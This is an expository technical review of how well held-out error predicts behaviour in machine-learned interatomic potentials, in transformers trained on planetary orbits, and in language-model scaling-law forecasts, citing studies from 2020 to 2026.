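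Average energy and force errors are a poor guide to errors in higher derivatives. Suppose a network's force has a ripple with an amplitude of 1 meV/Å that repeats every 0.01 Å. The ripple would hardly affect the force error, but it would change the slope of the force by up to 0.6 eV/Å² and the next derivative by up to 395 eV/Å³.

Fu and colleagues changed one feature of eSEN at a time to find out which matter. One change limited each atom to its 30 nearest neighbors. This saves time, but a tiny movement can swap one neighbor for another, and the predicted energy then jumps. Another removed the envelope, a function that smoothly reduces a neighbor's influence to zero as it approaches the cutoff distance. A third used 512 functions instead of 10 to describe distance, which makes the network more sensitive to small shifts.

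The networks were tested on unfamiliar systems. The crystal networks were used to simulate 27 metals with an atom missing, each at three temperatures. The networks trained on SPICE, a set of organic molecules, were used to simulate seven molecules much larger than those in the set. Every simulation lasted 100 picoseconds, divided into 20,000 steps for the metals and 100,000 for the molecules.

| Version of eSEN | Held-out force error, crystals (meV/Å) | Energy conserved, metals | Held-out force error, molecules (meV/Å) | Energy conserved, large molecules |
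|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 | yes | 6.36 | yes |
| Direct forces | 43.62 | no | 10.98 | no |
| Neighbor limit | 44.11 | no | 6.52 | no |
| No envelope | 44.69 | no | 6.33 | no |
| 512 distance functions | 48.29 | no | 5.40 | yes |

On crystals, the held-out errors of the first four versions are within 1.1 meV/Å of each other, but only one of these versions conserved energy. The held-out error barely reflected these failures because the jumps affect few of the arrangements in a test set. A simulation of 20,000 steps can pass through the affected arrangements repeatedly.

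*ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), which describes another family of potentials, disagrees about the importance of smoothing at the cutoff. In its comparisons, energy drift depended mainly on whether training had converged. For silicon, a checkpoint saved before convergence drifted more than a hundred times faster than the finished network of the same design. The two studies used different networks and tests, so both could be right about their own models. They agree that a network needs more than the right architecture. In *ALIGNN 2.0*, drift fell steadily as training progressed, and the metals with the highest force errors drifted most.

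### Held-out error among models that conserve energy

The conservation test needs no quantum calculations, because the total energy is already known to stay constant. Fu and colleagues examined whether a model's held-out energy error predicted how well it computes physical properties. The relation was weak across all models, but among those that passed the conservation test, the energy error correlated strongly with errors in thermal conductivity and in vibrational entropy, a measure of the disorder due to the atoms' vibrations. Both properties depend on the second or third derivatives of the energy.

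Their benchmark results for models trained on MPTrj show the pattern. The energy error is an average over new crystals, and a conductivity error of 0 is perfect.

| Model | Energy error (eV per atom) | Thermal conductivity error | Conserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | 0.033 | 0.340 | yes |
| EquiformerV2 | 0.036 | 1.676 | no |
| SevenNet | 0.044 | 0.550 | yes |
| ORB | 0.045 | 1.725 | no |
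| GRACE | 0.052 | 0.525 | yes |
| MACE | 0.057 | 0.647 | yes |
| CHGNet | 0.063 | 1.717 | no |

EquiformerV2 has the second-lowest energy error but a conductivity error five times that of eSEN. CHGNet also failed the test, although it does not predict forces directly. The other four models rank in almost the same order by energy error as by conductivity error.

Four models is a small sample, and energy error and conductivity error are only weakly related across the benchmark as a whole. The rank correlation between them is 0.29 across all eleven models listed. MatRIS, DPA3 and AlphaNet, for example, have energy errors between 0.037 and 0.041 but conductivity errors between 0.86 and 1.31. The variants of eSEN provide better evidence because they differ in one feature at a time, and the correlation was also strong among the variants that passed.

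Failing the test affected some predictions more than others. The neighbor limit, the missing envelope and the 512 distance functions made predictions of thermal conductivity much worse but had little effect on those of properties that depend only on small vibrations. Fu and colleagues conclude that once a model passes the test, developers may be able to use its held-out error to judge its physical accuracy. Similarly, the spring readings predicted the stretch at 10 newtons only once Hooke's law had ruled out the other curves. Conservation of energy also rules out many functions that fit the known forces. Calculating forces from an energy builds part of this law into the network as an inductive bias, an approach also relevant to predicting orbits.

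### Fast forces with occasional corrections

Predicting forces directly remains attractive because computing them as the slope of an energy makes each prediction two to three times slower. A common way to control heating is a thermostat, a rule that adjusts the atoms' speeds towards a target temperature. Bigi and colleagues found that this hides the problem without solving it. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately held the temperature but slowed diffusion by a factor of about five. A thermostat that adjusted all speeds together kept the average temperature in ORB's simulation within 1 degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

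The proposed solution is a network that predicts both direct and conservative forces. The simulation uses the direct forces at every step and applies a correction from the conservative forces at every eighth step. The results were essentially the same as with conservative forces throughout, and the simulation took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. The network's held-out errors were less than 10% worse than those of networks trained to predict one kind of force.

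Direct forces can also speed up training. Fu and colleagues first trained eSEN on direct forces, then replaced that output with conservative forces, which are computed from the energy, and continued training. The resulting network reached a lower held-out loss than one trained on conservative forces from the start, in 40% less time. So the objection to direct forces applies to simulations that rely on them alone.

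### What the benchmarks of 2026 measure

Newer benchmarks run simulations with the models. Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Mat*, compared 15 general-purpose models with 17 simulations driven by quantum calculations, at temperatures from 293 to 1,500 K. The typical force error fell from 166 meV/Å in the oldest group of models to 54 meV/Å in the newest. Across models, lower force error correlated strongly with more accurate atomic structure and vibrations. This is good evidence that force error is a useful guide, but *Dyna-Mat* measured it on atomic arrangements from the quantum simulations, which are the conditions of interest. An ordinary held-out set may not contain such arrangements.

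Pressure was an exception to the pattern, because the newest group of models had the lowest force errors but the highest typical pressure error, 3.40 gigapascals against 0.82 for the oldest group. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect that the training data contain imprecise values for stress, which determines the pressure. UMA-M, a recent model, also predicted the structure of one platinum-cobalt alloy less accurately than much older models did, a failure that is not visible in the average. The alloy's measured dimensions were far from those at which UMA-M predicts zero pressure, and simulations with a smaller model from the same family became reasonable after the researchers used the model to adjust the dimensions.

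Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, ran fourteen tests on 64 models, using tests whose correct answers follow exactly from mathematics or physics. One checks that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, and another that a simulation run forward and then backward returns to its start. A model that deviates from the exact answer by $d$ scores $e^{-d/\lambda}$ on that test, where $\lambda$ sets how strict the test is, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the fourteen. All 64 models have held-out errors close to the accuracy of quantum calculations, yet their overall scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.01. The direct-force models did badly on all four tests of whether forces and stresses come from a single energy.

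A low score does not always mean poor simulations. PET-OAM-XL scored only 0.11, mainly because its predictions change when a molecule rotates, but it had the lowest structural error of all the models in Dyna-Mat. ORB-v2 came last with 0.01, but it ranked first among ten models in the heating test of MLIP Arena, a public benchmark that counts how many simulations keep running as the temperature rises. A simulation can run to the end without being physically right, and a model can break an exact law with little effect on a particular property.

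MLIP Arena also includes chemical reactions. *FACTO* (2026) reports that its models stayed stable through a 384-atom simulation of burning hydrogen that ran for two million steps. Bonds break and form throughout such a run, so it tests arrangements far from the resting structures that make up much of the usual training data.

A model can also get worse at predicting how a material behaves while its force error on that material falls. In *ILMlip*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) trained a general-purpose model further on six specific materials. In a lithium-silicon compound, this raised the simulated diffusion coefficient of lithium from 0.014 to 0.043 Å² per picosecond, close to the reference value of 0.041. In a potassium hydroxide solution, the extra training cut the force error from 152 to 40 meV/Å, but the simulated water went from diffusing 8% too slowly to diffusing about 1.6 times too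 fast.

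## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

The networks that simulate atoms train on known forces, but a network can also train on positions alone. Researchers have trained transformers on planetary orbits to test whether they learn the force law that produced the orbits. A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence by combining information from the earlier items, which are called tokens. Language models are transformers that predict the next piece of a text, and the same design can predict a planet's next position.

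Johannes Kepler described planetary motion geometrically in the early 1600s. Each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Isaac Newton later derived these patterns from a force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For a lone planet the two accounts predict the same orbit. Newton's law also covers cases where Kepler's ellipses fail, such as three stars circling one another.

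### Accurate forecasts of simulated orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences, each from a different simulated solar system with one to ten planets. Each sequence has 1,000 positions with two coordinates each, for a total of 20 billion tokens. The coordinates range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins, so the transformer predicts a bin rather than an exact number.

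The predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on new systems from the same simulator. The table compares their mean squared error with that of two simple methods for forecasts of different lengths.

| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.139 |
| Repeat the last position | 0.00012 | 0.00014 | 0.040 |
| Transformer | 0.00000002 | 0.00000002 | 0.00004 |

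At one step, the transformer's error is about 6,000 times lower than that of repeating the last position, and at 100 steps it is about 1,000 times lower.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues argue that a network has learned Newtonian mechanics only if it relies on the system's state when it learns something new from a few examples. The state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together determine the rest of the orbit. They test for this reliance with what they call an inductive bias probe.

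1. Draw a random weighted sum of the six numbers that describe the state of a planet and its star. (They drew 50 and kept the one that best preserved the distances between states.)
2. Take 100 sequences and compute this sum at one random point in each.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 answers, which means continuing its training briefly on the new task.
4. Repeat with other weighted sums until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
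5. Run every copy on the same unseen sequences. For each pair of sequences, measure how far apart the copies' answers are on average.
6. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the positions, and compare the results.

If the transformer's copies had learned from the state, they would have given nearly the same answers for two sequences with nearly the same state, as the oracle does. The probe checks for this rather than marking answers right or wrong, because 100 examples are compatible with many rules. The copies often gave different answers for similar states, and they often gave similar answers for very different states.

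### Five laws of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues also tested the force directly. For the eight planets of our solar system, they fine-tuned the transformer on the true force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of 1,000 predictions gave five different formulas, including

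$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five equations don't contain the distance. The oracle in this test averaged the two training examples with the most similar states, and the search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

These formulas probably don't describe any calculation inside the transformer. The search returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple law, and that formula is likely to be strange. The formulas are still good evidence that the predicted forces don't follow the inverse-square law.

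The comparison with the oracle is uneven, though, because the oracle received the masses and the transformer received only the orbit. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which is hard to infer from the orbit because a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses visibly affect the motion. The search then returned $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which is simpler but still wrong.

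Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly did poorly. They received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that these values were forces. Such models can write out Newton's law on request, so failing this kind of test doesn't prove that a network hasn't learned the law.

### Continuous coordinates and noisy training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the transformer's design and propose three changes. They tested these changes mainly on a simpler dataset, in which a single planet orbits a star that always has the same mass.

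The first change replaces the bins with continuous coordinates. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that are random before training, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues used the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released to fit the best linear formula for recovering a bin's coordinate from its list. The formula had an $R^2$ of 0.86, which means a typical error of about 11 AU over a range of 100 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

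The 0.86 measures only what a linear formula can extract, and a transformer that forecasts positions so accurately must hold the coordinates in some less direct form. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they call this result a deal breaker, arguing that a network without accurate distances can't compute a force that depends on distance.

Fewer bins and more data both improved the map. From 25 small runs on sine waves, Liu and colleagues fitted

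$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}},$$

where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens. This formula is itself a close fit that extrapolates badly. It matches the runs behind it with an $R^2$ of 0.995, but for 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens it gives less than a millionth, and the orbit transformer's figure was 0.14. The orbit transformer differed in other ways too, but gains also slowed markedly in larger runs on sine waves.

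A network given continuous coordinates doesn't need such a map, because nearby positions are already nearby numbers. But Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when a network runs on its own predictions. Without bins to limit the possible predictions, small errors grew until the planet fell into the star or flew away.

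Their second change therefore adds random noise to the past positions during training but keeps the exact next position as the target, so the network learns to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, on orbits whose average radius was roughly 0.5 to 2. With the noise tuned, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than the best choice of bins for every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful.

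The added noise also raises the noise floor of the training loss, which would be zero if the past positions were exact. Training on the task with the higher floor produced the better orbits.

### Ellipses from a long window, forces from a short one

Even with both changes, the network did not represent Newton's force precisely until Liu and colleagues also cut the context window, the number of past positions available to the transformer, from 100 to 2. They fitted linear formulas to the network's internal signals to see which physical quantities they could recover. For the force, they looked for its strength and its two components. For the orbit's ellipse, they looked for the lengths of the two axes and a vector that gives the ellipse's direction and elongation.

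| Context window | $R^2$ for force quantities | $R^2$ for ellipse quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's method needs very little of the past. If $\Delta t$ is the time between positions and $\mathbf a$ the acceleration, then approximately

$$\mathbf r_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_i - \mathbf r_{i-1} + \mathbf a(\mathbf r_i)\,\Delta t^2.$$

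The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. For example, on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration is also 1, a planet moves from $(0.980, -0.199)$ to $(1, 0)$ in one step of $\Delta t = 0.2$. Continuing in a straight line would take it to $(1.020, 0.199)$. The star's pull shifts this by 0.04 to $(0.980, 0.199)$, which is correct to within 0.0002. A network that sees only two positions can't find a pattern in earlier ones, and the direct way to lower its loss is to compute this correction, which is proportional to the force.

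Kepler's method uses the whole past. Every ellipse with the star at a focus satisfies

$$r = p - e_x x - e_y y,$$

where $(x, y)$ is the planet's position, $r$ its distance from the star, and $p$, $e_x$ and $e_y$ are constants of that orbit. Three exact positions are enough to solve for the constants. If the positions are noisy, a hundred of them give a far better estimate, because the errors partly cancel. A long window therefore favors fitting an ellipse, and longer windows did give lower prediction errors in the experiments. Anyone who chose between these networks by prediction error would pick the one that fits ellipses.

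Two positions are enough here only because the star's mass never varies. They give the planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so a network would need at least three positions on the data of Vafa and colleagues, where stars range from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the inductive bias probe or symbolic regression on their short-window network. Their linear formulas show that the force is present in the network's signals, but not that the network would use it in a new task.

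### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning alters the network it is supposed to test. They repeated the orbit experiment with and without fine-tuning. When they froze the network and fitted only a linear formula to its signals, they recovered inverse-square scaling with a correlation above 0.90, even on systems outside the training conditions. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. The deeper layers had lost quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

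Freezing the network doesn't always reveal a force, however. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fitted linear formulas for acceleration to four frozen transformers of about the same size, trained on 100,000 one-planet systems. The formulas' squared errors were 98.7% to 99.4% of those from always predicting zero. The two studies used different networks and target quantities, so it remains unclear how often a transformer trained on positions contains a usable force.

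### Predictions under new conditions

Different force laws can produce the same orbit, just as different curves could fit the five spring readings. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares an inverse-square pull with one that grows in proportion to distance, like a spring's. If both have strength 1 at radius 1, a planet that starts there at the right speed follows the same circle under either law, so no recording of that orbit, however long and precise, can show which law applies. But if the planet starts from rest at radius 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second.

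Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their transformers on heavier stars, wider orbits, or planets that pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues forecast orbits for new systems drawn from the same distributions as the training data, and their symbolic regression used states close to the fine-tuning examples. Liu and colleagues generated 50 further positions on orbits from the training range of shapes and sizes. They only "speculate" that a force-based network would work better under new conditions. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), Ziming Liu adds that the Keplerian network is a valid model of this one task, though a geometric approach would fail for chaotic motion.

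Which network extrapolates better should depend on what changes. If a passing body knocks the planet into a new orbit, the short-window network has all the information it needs after two positions on that orbit, while the long-window network still has 98 positions from the old ellipse. But if the star is twice as heavy as in training, the short-window network would compute only half the true pull, whereas the long window at least contains the shape of the new orbit and the planet's speed along it. The training orbits also cover only distances from 0.1 to 3.6 from the star, and a force learned there need not follow the inverse-square law at 10, because an ordinary network cannot represent that law exactly.

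Failure to recover a force law doesn't prove that a model extrapolates poorly. When Christou and colleagues had the four transformers with almost unreadable accelerations forecast 400 positions, their mean squared errors ranged from 5.0 to 16.6 AU². Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to five types of network trained on the board game Othello. Those that did better on the probe tended to adapt better to new questions about the board, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the question and the measure of success. This result concerns learning new tasks and doesn't show whether the probe predicts how well a model forecasts orbits under new conditions.

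Christou and colleagues tried to improve the forecasts by also training a transformer to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The median error over five runs fell from 0.18 to 0.13 AU². But when they also gave the networks the masses and velocities, the extra training lowered the average error in only three of twelve test conditions.

The researchers also tested how well their transformers extrapolated after training on one planet per star. They added a second planet that exerted no pull, so the first planet's true orbit stayed the same, and measured the forecast error for the first planet.

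| Method | Error with one planet (AU²) | Error with a second planet (AU²) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute positions | 5.5 | 197 |
| Transformer, positions relative to the star | 0.66 | 5.0 |
| The same, with an added geometric component | 0.62 | 12,795 |
| Repeat the last position | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The geometric component adds up contributions from all the other bodies, and during training the only other body was the star. This version had the lowest error of the three transformers on the standard held-out test, 0.06 AU² compared with 0.20 and 1.08, but it failed by far the worst here. The failure disappeared when Christou and colleagues ran the network on each planet and its star separately, which is justified only if the planets don't affect each other.

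## Scaling laws for the loss of larger AI models

A large language model costs so much to train that developers want to know how good it will be before they start. They train a series of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend the curve to the size they have planned.

A scaling law involves two losses. The first is the language model's loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over text the model did not train on, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7%, and a loss of 1.76 to about 17%. These losses are the data for the scaling law, as the stretches were for the spring. The second is the scaling law's fitting loss, which measures how far the curve misses the losses of the small models. A developer needs to know whether a low fitting loss means the curve will accurately predict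 the large model's loss.

The usual curve is

$$L(x) = E + A\,x^{-\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the scale of the training run. It can be the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. $E$ is a floor, the loss that remains however large $x$ becomes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks as $x$ grows, and each tenfold increase in $x$ divides it by $10^\alpha$.

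### Leaving out the floor

Suppose the true values are $E = 1.7$, $A = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, and a developer has trained models at $x = 1$ and $x = 10$, with losses of 2.70 and 2.20. If the developer fits a power law without $E$ to these two points, the result is $2.7\,x^{-0.089}$.

| $x$ | True loss | Power law without a floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 0 |
| 3.16 | 2.41 | 2.44 | +1.2% |
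| 10 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 1.79 | −8% |
| 1,000 | 1.83 | 1.46 | −20% |
| 10,000 | 1.76 | 1.19 | −32% |

The loss of a third model midway between the first two (on a logarithmic scale) would differ from the curve by only 1.2%, which is easy to mistake for chance. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) cites differences of up to 3.5% between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Beyond about $x = 184$, however, the power law predicts losses below 1.7, which no model can reach.

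The fitted exponent is 0.089, less than a third of the true 0.3. A smaller exponent means a slower decline, but the fitted curve has no floor, so its predictions end up far too low.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same problem with real models. They refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a public series of language models, with and without a floor. Omitting the floor cut the exponent nearly in half, and they warn that doing so can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. It also made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times larger, so the mistake was visible in the fitting loss. It would not be visible with only two data points, because a curve without a floor can fit both exactly.

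A developer who includes a floor still has to estimate its value. If the developer in the example assumes a floor of 1.6, the best curve through the same two points is off by only 0.2% midway between them, but at $x = 10{,}000$ it predicts 1.70, which is 4% too low. The exponent is also uncertain, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that this uncertainty has a larger effect the further the curve extends. An error of 0.03 in the exponent changes the part of the loss above the floor by 7% for a tenfold extrapolation and by 32% for a 10,000-fold one.

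*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured this uncertainty by fitting separate curves to independent samples of 128 training runs, on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, and their floors varied widely. Assumptions about the floor can even change which of two designs looks better. In a comparison of two places to put the layers that rescale a transformer's signals, one design stayed ahead at every size if both shared a floor, but the other appeared to overtake it at sizes beyond those tested if each had its own.

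### The exponent that fits best

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* that the best-fitting exponent can differ from the one that extrapolates best. They trained an image model on up to 2 billion examples and tracked its error rate on ImageNet photographs. They fitted curves with a floor to the results for up to 500 million examples. Five curves, with exponents $\alpha$ between 0.24 and 0.40, almost overlapped on those data. The curve with $\alpha = 0.24$ fitted best, but the one with $\alpha = 0.40$ best predicted the error rate between 1 and 2 billion examples.

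They therefore proposed scoring scaling laws on larger runs withheld from the fit, and compared four formulas in this way. The first was a pure power law and the second added a floor. The third levels off in a different way, through the formula $\beta(x^{-1}+\gamma)^{\alpha}$. Their own formula, the fourth, is

$$\frac{L - E}{(L_0 - L)^{a}} = A\,x^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss from random guessing. It also allows for a slow start, when a model has seen too little data to do much better than guess. With $a = 0$ it becomes the ordinary curve with a floor. The table gives the range of typical extrapolation errors across the tasks in each group.

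| Tasks | Power law | With a floor | Third formula | Fourth formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (5) | 17–26% | 1.3–5.6% | 1.6–8.9% | 1.0–3.0% |
| Language modeling (5) | 1.5–2.3% | 0.06–0.19% | 0.07–0.52% | 0.03–0.19% |
| Language tasks from BIG-Bench (10) | 0.4–3.2% | 0.4–3.2% | 0.2–1.7% | 0.2–1.8% |

The fourth formula extrapolated best on more than 70% of the 72 image-classification tasks. The floor mattered most in translation, where the pure power law was off by at least 17% after one doubling of the data. The floor made almost no difference on the BIG-Bench tasks, which measure success at particular skills such as converting units. All these tests covered only about the upper half of the range of $x$, so they are weak evidence about a run a hundred times larger.

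A curve chosen because it predicts withheld runs well can still fail on larger datasets. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models to predict a car's path from camera images. They fitted the same four formulas to results from 16 to 512 hours of driving and chose the ones that best predicted the results at 1,024 and 2,048 hours. After refitting the chosen formulas to all results up to 2,048 hours, they estimated how much data the models would need to reach the accuracy observed at 8,192 hours. The curve for all driving gave 4,793 hours, and the curve for turns gave 2,789. Seven of the eight predictions they report were too optimistic.

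The extrapolation error looks worse than it is when measured in hours of driving data. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the models' error by less than 3%, so a curve that is about 2% too low can understate the required data by nearly half. For someone who has to pay for the data, the error in hours is still the one that matters.

### The 2020 recommendation and its revision

Developers also use scaling laws to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations. The best model size for a budget $C$ grows roughly as $C^a$, and researchers estimate $a$ from small runs.

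In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the exponent $a$ at 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction. If $a$ is 0.73, a developer with 100 times more compute should train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more data. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated $a$ at about 0.5, which means the model and the data should each be ten times larger. They used their result to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of compute.

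In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the method step by step. The table shows their estimates on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

| Method | Estimate of $a$ | $R^2$ of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 |
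| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Adding learning-rate decay | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The estimate furthest from the final one had the best fit. A good fit couldn't reveal the problem because each flaw affected the small models most and shrank smoothly as the models grew. For example, leaving out the last layer understated the compute of the largest models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. The 2020 method also used a fixed-length warmup, an initial period in which the training steps gradually get larger, that lasted about as long as the smallest models should have trained in total. The points therefore lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but the line's slope partly reflected how badly the small models had been trained.

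Later studies disagree about how much each flaw contributed. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed learning-rate decay, the gradual shrinking of the training steps, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments it only moved $a$ from 0.60 to 0.57. Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the gap to the small size of the models and to a parameter count that excluded embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of the gap with two-layer transformers by changing only how they counted parameters. They found that $a$ was 0.74 without embeddings, but that the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate when embeddings were included. They suggest that the other factors may matter more in deeper models.

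### Forecasts for withheld larger runs

Choshen and colleagues ran the broadest test, collecting losses for 485 published models in more than 40 families. For each family, they withheld the largest model and predicted its loss by fitting a curve to the losses of the smaller ones. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4%. This was more accurate than assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one, which gave an average error of 18%.

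Some forecasts were much worse. When the researchers borrowed part of the curve from another model family, their predictions for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when the largest fitted model had 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. A single unlucky training run could also make a curve inaccurate, and cross-validation among the smaller models failed to detect the problem.

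More recent forecasts, from runs that researchers designed for forecasting, have often been much more accurate. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a curve to particle-physics models and then trained five more, using up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a similar test on Delphi, a series of open language models from the Marin project. It reports a forecast within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, made with 300 times less compute than the model's training run. The team registered the forecast in advance, so it could not have chosen the curve after seeing the result.

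Marin predicted a final loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was lower.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) extends the range of successful predictions to up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs. Its formula comes from a simplified model of the training process and outperformed the one Hoffmann and colleagues used.

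That formula, usually called the Chinchilla law, is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

The Chinchilla law implies that extra data lower the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that enlarging the model and the data together helps more than the law predicts. They raised the sum of the law's last two terms to a power $k$, which is 1 in the Chinchilla law and was between 0.31 and 0.45 in their main fits. The table compares the formulas on 134 of their own training runs and on three withheld runs that used about ten times more compute than any of the 134.

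| Formula | $R^2$ within the range | Error within the range | Error on the three largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.992 | 0.81% | 5.17% |
| Farseer (nine adjustable numbers) | 0.967 | 1.66% | 3.98% |
| Skaling | 0.998 | 0.33% | 0.70% |

The $R^2$ and the first error come from held-out runs within the fitted range. The Chinchilla law does better than Farseer on those runs but worse on the largest ones. On a second dataset, the Chinchilla and Skaling formulas had similar errors for the largest runs, 2.46% and 2.31%, so the Skaling formula does not always help much.

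The two formulas also give very different floors for the loss on the first dataset, 1.75 for Chinchilla and 1.14 for Skaling. An accurate forecast at ten times the compute therefore does not show where the loss will eventually level off. Videau and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that none of their runs were large enough to distinguish the floor from a part of the loss that falls very slowly.

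Barkeshli and colleagues recommend a different replacement for the Chinchilla law, a small neural network fitted to the losses. On the original Chinchilla data, it nearly halved the held-out error. But they chose the held-out runs at random, so the test shows an advantage only for interpolating between the fitted runs, which is mainly how they use the network.

### What the accurate forecasts have in common

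The accurate forecasts use small and large models from one family, with the same design and the same kind of data. Within a family, keeping the ratio of data to parameters fixed also helps. Videau and colleagues withheld the runs that used the most compute at each ratio, then predicted their loss. A simple curve that levels off at a minimum loss, fitted to that ratio alone, had an average error of 0.99%, compared with 2.34% for the Chinchilla law fitted to all ratios at once.

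The small models also need to be well trained. Lourie and colleagues tested this by varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size. With 4 combinations, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256, it accurately predicted the loss of a model about eight times larger than any in the fit. Small models need the most searching because fewer settings suit them. About 8% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. The particle-physics team likewise tried several learning rates and random starts at each size and kept the best run.

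Settings that suit small models may not suit large ones. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) examined recipes for training repeatedly on a limited amount of text. An earlier scaling law implied that, beyond a modest budget, more compute would make the loss rise. Previous work on such recipes did not show this because it covered only budgets at which the loss was still falling. When Baron and colleagues adjusted the settings with scale and averaged the predictions of several models, the loss kept falling as compute grew.

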